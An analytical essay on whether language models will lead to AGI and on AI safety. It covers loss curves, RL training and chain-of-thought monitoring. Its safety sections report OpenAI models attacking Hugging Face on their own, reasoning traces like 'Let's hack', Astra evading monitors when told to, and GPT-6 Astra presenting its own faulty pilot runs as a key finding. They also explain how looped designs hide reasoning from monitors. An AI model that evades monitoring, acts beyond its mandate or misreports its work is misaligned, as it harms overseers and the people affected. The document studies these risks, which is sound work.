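ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to work out by experimenting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the leading models scored under 1%. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard set-up. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that set-up and 100% on one that testers had adapted to OpenAI's models, so its last 30 points came from the software around the model.

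AI also proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Huxiu's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026) reports that mathematicians at Anthropic worked with Claude on the proof, which runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that in December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. The conjecture held that any smooth four-dimensional shape that is topologically equivalent to a sphere is also equivalent to it for the purposes of calculus.

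Lean applies explicit rules mechanically, which makes it symbolic AI in the old sense, so a respondent who expected symbolic methods to matter could cite those 17 million lines. But Lean only checks proofs, and most respondents presumably meant that symbolic AI would do much of the reasoning. If so, they badly underestimated neural networks.

These results make it very hard to argue that language models only recombine what people already know. They are weaker evidence about AGI as a whole, because mathematics suits today's training unusually well. A program can check a proof, but not a business decision such as whether to open an office in Lisbon.

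### OpenAI's loss curve

Until November 2026, outsiders mostly had to guess whether pre-training at the closed labs was still improving. Then OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record, going back to GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The measure is log-perplexity, another name for loss, on a fixed set of OpenAI's code that the models had not trained on. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the calculation uses natural logarithms, so a log-perplexity of L means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of e^−L.

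overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures, to which the last column adds the conversion:

| Log-perplexity | Milestone, according to OpenAI | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% |
| 0.76 | A model starts producing groundbreaking mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68–0.70 | OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 50% |

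A model's improvement from 40% to 47% matters more than it sounds, because a program can run to thousands of tokens and small improvements on each one add up.

The decline was also uneven. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data from OpenAI's models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a research group that tests AI systems. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and just under one at the later rate. Techkoll reports that METR has since put the speed-up at between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the lines.

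This apparent good news for those who bet on scaling may only reflect OpenAI catching up after a delay. gw (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then fixed the problem. It could then apply what it had learned in the meantime, and use the chips it had accumulated, in a few quick steps. The bend in the line coincides with a model that Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If this explanation is right, the line should bend back once the company has caught up.

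The curve's shape may also be an artefact of measurement, a worry that Mowshowitz (2026) relays from the philosopher Toby Ord in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI admits that the test set is small, and it changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which could have hidden some real progress in the flat years. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, which makes it less likely that the shape is purely an artefact.

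Taken at face value, the flat stretch is as informative as the drop. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's base models (models that have had only pre-training) barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5, a larger model. Someone who said in 2025 that pre-training had stalled would have been more or less right about OpenAI's models, but wrong if they meant that the method itself had stopped working.

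Pre-training can also improve without more compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. Newer text made training 12 times as efficient, while newer recipes, including changes to the architecture, made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute, so the balance could be different at the frontier. But if it is similar, six years of work on model design achieved less than better collection and filtering of text. This could mean that architecture matters little, as Amodei would expect, or that researchers spent those years refining one architecture.

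### The missing abilities

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (October 2026) tested models on work that Epoch AI's staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The researchers would have sent the work on every task back for revision if a person had submitted it. They had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

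A month later, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If the two rounds of tests are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points in one release, which is very fast progress on the sort of work that benchmarks usually miss. Still, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

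Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, and the business professor Ethan Mollick calls it "jagged AGI". A system can evidently be far better than most people at one kind of intellectual work and worse than an ordinary employee at another, so "roughly the full range" is the hard part of the definition of AGI.

In January 2026, Hassabis thought the missing abilities were continual learning, memory and long-term planning. AAAI's panel had named nearly the same ones a year earlier, along with causal reasoning and a grasp of the physical world. Planning has clearly improved. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Continual learning has improved much less. Someone at Epoch AI who gets corrections on a chart will usually do better the next week, but Fable 5.2 will do better only if it is given the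 corrections again.

Whether that is a fundamental gap or a minor problem depends on how far good notes can replace learning, which nobody knows yet. Pachocki and Vinyals expect notes and context to replace much of it. Tworek doesn't, which is partly why he left OpenAI.

### Was o1 a new paradigm?

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first of what people now call reasoning models. OpenAI hasn't published its full training method, but DeepSeek described a similar one a few months later. DeepSeek started with a pre-trained model and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. The model tried each problem several times, writing out a long chain of reasoning before each answer.

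Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the average is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, each attempt's score is its reward minus the average, which is +0.75 for the two successes and −0.25 for the six failures. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts a little more likely and those in the failed ones a little less likely. Over many problems, the model learns to check its work and abandon dead ends, because attempts that include those steps succeed more often. It also does better when it has longer to think, so thinking time became a second thing labs could scale.

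People who call RL training a new paradigm can point out that pre-training loss, the field's standard measure of progress, didn't capture one of its largest advances. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. For comparison, the record on Epoch AI's index rose by less than nine points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's head of science, led the work on scaling laws that made loss the standard measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he makes the general point that loss doesn't depend on the RL stage at all.

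Progress also sped up. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of capability jumped when reasoning models arrived and then rose two to three times as fast as before. But several things changed in the same few months, including how much computing models did while answering, so the speedup cannot all be attributed to RL. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* describes RL scaling as a new "paradigm" that raised capability for a fraction of the training compute.

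Pachocki disagrees. He writes that AI developers use a variety of methods, but that these are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Raschka similarly thinks that pre-training gives a model knowledge and later training lets it access that knowledge.

RL can hardly teach a model to solve a problem that it would solve only once in a million tries. If a model attempts a problem eight times and always fails, the average score is 0, no attempt does better than the average, and the model learns nothing. RL therefore works only where pre-training has already brought success within reach. OpenAI ran into the same obstacle with Universe. But a model that masters easy problems starts to succeed occasionally at harder ones, so this obstacle doesn't settle how far RL can go.

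Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. Capability still rose in newer models, at about half the speed of the open-weight frontier as a whole (range 35% to 75%). This suggests that better text prediction by base models and other improvements contribute about equally to progress. Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for the closed labs.

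Reasoning models changed the field's standards of success most, since labs now care more about solving problems than predicting text. They changed its methods partly and its tools least, because the work still runs on transformers and the same chips. So even in the loose sense of "paradigm", one could reasonably call reasoning models either a new paradigm or an extension of the old one.

The definition of "LLM" matters more than it should, because much of the argument over whether "LLMs alone" can reach AGI depends on it. A sceptic who said in 2023 that bigger text predictors would not be enough can point out that most of OpenAI's progress over the next two and a half years came from something else. A believer can reply that o3 is a large language model by any definition. Both can claim to be right without disagreeing about any facts. Silver's position has a similar problem, since a lab could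 follow much of his advice by doing 95% of a language model's training with RL.

The AAAI result is ambiguous for the same reason. If respondents took "current approaches" to mean only pre-training, OpenAI's flat years support their view. If they also included RL on top of pre-training, which was already public when the report appeared, developments since then should have changed quite a few minds.

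A lab setting a budget would do better to ask how much of what it already owns would stay useful after the next change in methods. Most of it stayed useful after the move to reasoning models, and most would again if continual learning required only that models keep better notes. If continual learning requires a different algorithm, far less would carry over, and a neolab's chances would look much better.

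### When AI does the research

AI systems that can do AI research might make this choice easier by allowing alternatives to be tested with fewer resources. Huxiu reports that OpenAI says its coding tool, Codex, already contributes to the company's insights about pre-training.

In the earlier example of five labs, a lab with 100 units of compute could properly test only one idea that needed 60. If an AI chose experiments well enough to halve the compute needed per idea, the lab could test three. The gain would be smaller for an idea that shows its value only at large scale, because choosing experiments well doesn't reduce the compute a large training run needs.

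Epoch AI's results are less encouraging. Hong found that models given research tasks in the November round reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would be a problem if they helped to choose between projects.

In the October round, GPT-6 Astra gave other models too few tokens in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An AI researcher that made this mistake when testing an unfamiliar architecture would report that the architecture didn't work. People make the same mistake when they test a new idea with too little compute, but an AI could make it far more often in the same time.

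Epoch AI's tests partly involved deciding what was interesting. The proofs show that AI can produce very original work when its results can be checked reliably. This is possible for some alternatives to the transformer, since an AI can train a new kind of language model alongside a transformer and compare their losses. It's much harder to score a system that is supposed to learn a job over six months. Automated research will therefore probably explore new ways of predicting text long before it explores the ideas that differ most from today's.

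Labs could also become more alike. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all take suggestions from models that learned from the same papers, most of which are about transformers, they may well get the same suggestions. But agents could still test more unusual ideas than people do if they run many more experiments. For example, a team of agents that runs 1,000 experiments, 1% of them unusual, tests ten unusual ideas, while a team of people that runs 50, 10% of them unusual, tests five.

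People disagree about whether any of this has already sped up progress. Anthropic's models began improving about twice as fast in late 2025, and many observers credit coding agents. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist thinks the cause was large-scale RL, which Anthropic adopted a year after OpenAI. OpenAI's models had made a similar jump in 2024, when agents were too weak to have caused it. Each lab has sped up once, whereas a self-reinforcing research loop should cause repeated accelerations.

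### What would tell the views apart

The easiest indicator to watch is OpenAI's loss over the next year. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the 2026 rate and more than three years at the old one. Pachocki thinks AI could bring an "avalanche" of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, in which case the loss curve should stay as steep or get steeper. If gw is right, it should flatten. Raschka would like to see the loss plotted against training compute instead of date, which would show how much of the drop came from using more compute.

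A flatter line wouldn't prove that the approach had reached its limit, though, since OpenAI's models improved a great deal during an earlier flat stretch. In a research note that Techkoll describes, METR staff suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long chain of output. This is only a hypothesis so far, but it could explain why the capability indexes show no bend in 2026 to match the bend in the loss.

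Tests that labs don't train for would give better evidence of whether RL teaches general skill. Epoch AI's fourth measure, based on a benchmark called WeirdML, gives a model five attempts to write working code without outside tools, and it showed no acceleration when reasoning models arrived. If scores on tests like this start to rise faster, RL is probably teaching something general. If they keep rising at the old rate while mathematics and programming scores rise much faster, labs are adding skills one at a time and would have to add a very large number to cover the full range of human work.

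Continual learning needs a longer test. An employer could give a model the same job for six months, let it take notes freely, and compare its improvement with a new employee's. Epoch AI already has suitable tasks and knows what its staff can do. If the model's work was much better in the sixth month than in the first, with its weights unchanged, Tworek's main reason for founding Core Automation would look weak. If the model stopped improving after two weeks while the employee kept improving, Hassabis would be right that something is missing.

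These results would not settle whether to spread research bets if a language model invented its own successor. Suppose Claude or GPT designed a learning algorithm unrelated to transformers, and a system using it became the first AGI. An alternative to language models would have been necessary, but the labs that had spent everything on language models would have found it first.

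## How the choice of approach affects AI safety

Safety researchers also bet on paradigms, because they want methods for controlling AGI to be ready before anyone builds it and so have to guess what kind of system it will be. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. Its first stated assumption is that the current paradigm will remain the main way of improving AI for the foreseeable future.

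Most of Shah and colleagues' reasons would be familiar to anyone who favours betting on one paradigm. The paradigm has a strong record, its inputs can plausibly keep growing at recent rates until about 2030, and they see no close competitor. Its success also discourages alternatives, because switching could waste much of what labs have already invested. But they note that a cheaper method becomes more attractive as frontier training gets more expensive.

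They also have a practical reason. They think powerful AI could arrive by 2030, so they favour safety measures that a lab can quickly apply to the models it already trains, and leave slower foundational work out of the plan.

The assumption could fail in two ways. If progress stalls, much of the safety research becomes irrelevant, but much of the danger also goes away. If a new paradigm takes over, AI keeps getting more capable while the safety methods no longer apply to it. In that case, Shah and colleagues write, "we will need to fundamentally reconsider our approach".

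Their definition of the current paradigm is very broad, covering learning and search, scaled up with compute and data and made more efficient by better algorithms. Their examples of systems outside it are ones that hardly learn at all and simulated copies of human brains, so LeCun, Silver and Tworek are arguably all working within it. But a safety method can depend on something much narrower, so it can stop working even if the current paradigm continues. This could happen to reading what a model writes while it thinks, which is one of the most useful safety methods labs have.

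### Why models reason in text

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read this text and flag signs that the model intends to do something harmful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports that when models misbehave, their chains of thought often show it, in phrases like "Let's hack". Chen and Pachocki of OpenAI co-wrote the paper. Sutskever endorsed it, but his own lab, SSI, has published nothing that shows whether its systems reason in text.

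Models' reasoning reveals this much partly because of how labs train them. RL mostly rewards correct answers, so it doesn't directly push a model to make its reasoning sound innocent. If a lab starts penalising suspicious thoughts, the model may learn to leave them out of its reasoning and carry on with the behaviour.

The design of the transformer matters too. It passes each token through a stack of layers in order, and each layer can use only the results of the layers before it. A later layer's result can reach earlier layers only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it back in. Korbak and colleagues conclude that on hard enough tasks, a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory.

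Suppose each layer can do one step of a calculation, and each step needs the result of the step before. A model with 48 layers can do 48 steps before it has to write something. A calculation of 1,000 steps takes at least 21 passes through the layers, so the model has to write down intermediate results at least 20 times, which gives a monitor at least 20 chances to see what it is doing.

Other designs can do more of a calculation without writing out intermediate results. Some experimental models feed the numbers from a late layer back in at the start without turning them into a word. A looped transformer sends each token through the same layers several times before it writes anything. If the 48-layer model loops four times, it can do 192 steps per token, so the same calculation needs only five written results, or two if it loops eight times.

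Labs have good reason to want models that reason in their internal states instead of in words. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while the internal state behind it consists of thousands of numbers, so converting that state to a token discards most of its information. But people can read words, and nobody can yet read the numbers nearly as well. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore considers it a significant drawback that these designs make models harder to monitor, at least until researchers can get similar insight from a model's internals.

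Even with an ordinary transformer, monitoring the written reasoning can miss harmful behavior. The model must write out some of its reasoning on a hard task, but that text might not include the part that would reveal the harm. A harmful act that takes little thought may leave no trace in the text.

Several of the neolabs' ideas would raise similar problems. A robot that plans with a JEPA compares predicted lists of numbers, so an overseer could inspect the planned actions but would have no chain of thought to read. If a model keeps learning after release, the tests it passed before release may be a poor guide to how it behaves months later.

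### What happened with Astra

Reading models' reasoning has proved useful. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that it can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and answers. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the think tank AI Policy Network said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI has said that its monitoring system would probably have caught the attack if it had been running.

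OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) later reported a "substantial decrease" in how much a monitor can learn from the model's reasoning. Astra writes shorter chains of thought than its predecessor, and sometimes almost none. It can also do much more without writing out its reasoning, and tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also found that Astra was more likely than its predecessor to respect security and safety restrictions, and released it on that basis.

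Kahn reported that part of Astra uses a looped design, and that OpenAI's researchers said they had limited the loops to keep the reasoning legible. The loops are a possible cause of the decline, though OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain one part of the problem, Astra's greater control over what its chain of thought contains. Korbak, by then at OpenAI, attributed the decline to the models becoming more intelligent, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. That is plausible, since a more capable model can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning, whatever its design. It is also the explanation that suits OpenAI best, and outsiders can't check it without knowing more about how the company built Astra.

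The best outside evidence comes from much smaller models. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) gave looped models questions along with the correct answers, presented as the user's guess. In one test they told the models to conceal that they were using the guess, and a monitor then judged from the reasoning whether they had used it. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the monitor's score on logic questions fell from 77.9% to 41.8% when the researchers increased the loops from four to eight. Scores also fell in science and engineering but stayed fairly stable on the other five tasks. Extra loops can therefore hide reasoning, but looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary ones of similar size or depth.

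Labs may be able to restore some lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that training directly for monitorability improved it, even in models where it had degraded. Nobody knows yet how well the gains persist after further training or when a model tries to evade monitoring.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says that for the method to work, the most advanced AIs "have to keep looking like LLMs". People who want labs to agree to this disagree about the terms. Labs could promise to avoid certain designs, but that might rule out some safe ones. Or they could promise to keep monitorability above some level, but one participant in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, a forum debate about reasoning in internal numbers, argues that monitorability tests alone will make models look safer than they are. The participant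 suggests combining the two promises.

### A brain in a basement

Loops modify the transformer, but the safety researcher Steven Byrnes is more worried about whatever replaces it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that superintelligence will come from a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet, similar to the one in the human brain. The human genome is fairly small, so he thinks the brain's basic design must be fairly simple. Yet people used that one design to invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes thinks LLMs lack this "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and make up for it with vast amounts of compute and engineering.

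Two of his guesses make this a safety problem. He thinks a single gaming graphics card could be enough to train such a system to human level. He also thinks that once such a system does anything impressive, it might need only zero to 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent. Ten people could do 30 person-years of work in three years, and at the lower end of his range there would be no warning.

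Tens of thousands of groups could train such a system, so governments that track giant data centres would miss most of them. Byrnes also expects it to be more prone to scheming and deception than LLMs are. Shah and colleagues' plan relies on the opposite assumption about speed, that general capabilities will make no large jump without a comparable increase in inputs such as compute and research effort. This would give them time to test their methods and fix what doesn't work.

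The brain is evidence that a much better learning algorithm is possible, but most of the rest of the case is argument. Byrnes bases his compute estimate on his views about what the brain computes. He doesn't defend that estimate in the essay, or his belief that LLMs will never reach superintelligence.

The most persuasive reply to *Foom & Doom 1* comes from a commenter who grants that intelligence has a simple core. The commenter points out that a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern LLMs, yet they took many years of research to develop. Developers could also combine a new algorithm with LLMs or with imitation of people, the commenter adds, which would smooth the transition. Moderately useful hybrids would then appear first and give people some warning.

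The long gap between backpropagation and AlexNet partly supports this reply, but compute is now far cheaper. A LessWrong commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that a training run that uses about as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime costs about $200,000, and will cost about $30,000 five years later. At that price, many more people will be able to test brain-like algorithms at full scale.

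Another reader objects that several rival architectures have matched the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Someone else answers that the rivals may all be limited by the overall approach they share. The exchange settles little, because nobody has tested the algorithm Byrnes has in mind.

He cited the Riemann hypothesis as a problem that might have an elegant solution nobody had found. That example has aged badly because the 2026 proof is enormously long, though a shorter one may exist.

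*New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that the key question is how big a paradigm change AGI needs, in reply to people who doubt LLMs and often conclude that AGI must be a long way off. The size of that change also matters for safety. Much of today's safety work should carry over if the next change is about as big as the one from chatbots to reasoning models, but little of it would still apply after the change that Byrnes expects.

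### One kind of system or many

Suppose five labs each build AGI, and each design has a 10% chance of containing a serious hidden flaw. If all five use the same design, there is a 10% chance that all their systems have the flaw and a 90% chance that none do. If they use five unrelated designs, the chance that all five are flawed falls to one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 41%.

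Having a variety of AGI systems is much safer if the sound ones can help contain a bad one, but much more dangerous if a single bad system can cause a catastrophe. A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* made the second point, noting that a single point of failure is also a single point of success. Much of the disagreement about diversity and safety is about which of these conditions holds, and there's no good evidence yet on how well one AGI could contain another.

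Concentration should also reduce the 10%, because safety researchers can all study the same kind of system. Davies and Bearman's audit is some evidence for this. They could assess OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind against the same five indicators of monitorability because all three build models that reason in text. No company reported all five indicators, but each was reported by at least one company, so the others could copy its methods.

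The evidence that a shared flaw can reach every lab is weaker. According to Davies and Bearman, all three companies have raised concerns about monitoring their recent models. But if greater capability is the cause, labs with more varied designs might have had the same trouble. The evidence is clearer outside safety, where several labs built oversized models after reading the same paper on scaling laws. Labs can copy a risky design just as easily. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting loops and extending them until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

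Spreading research bets might also lead to a safer design. One LessWrong reader expects many possible successors to LLMs, "some safer than others". Nobody has shown that any particular successor would be safer, but LLMs are decent evidence that approaches differ in safety. Unlike AlphaGo and OpenAI's Dota system, they can write out reasoning that people can read. OpenAI moved from games to language because language models worked better, and it was lucky that this reasoning also gave it a way to monitor its models.

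A safer design helps only if labs use it even when a riskier one is cheaper or more capable. OpenAI released Astra despite the drop in monitorability. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

A wider range of designs also makes oversight more work. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) calls for companies to report the "opaque serial depth" of each near-frontier model, including internal prototypes. This is roughly how many steps in a row a model can take without writing anything readable. Outside experts would verify the figures and run their own tests. This process is manageable for a few companies that build similar transformers, but it would be much harder for 40 neolabs with 40 designs. The figure would also reveal little about a system that never writes anything.

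Rules based on compute have a similar weakness. If a law covers only training runs above a certain size, a lab whose method needs a hundredth as much compute could build an equally capable system without being covered. So far, no lab has shown that it has such a method. Byrnes thinks it's a waste of time even to discuss regulating researchers who test new algorithms on toy models and publish the results.

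Byrnes also worries that campaigns against LLMs could backfire. Researchers who want to replace LLMs often describe their own work as more controllable or robust, and he thinks they sincerely believe it. They can tell campaigners that they dislike LLMs too and then win support for research that Byrnes considers far more dangerous.
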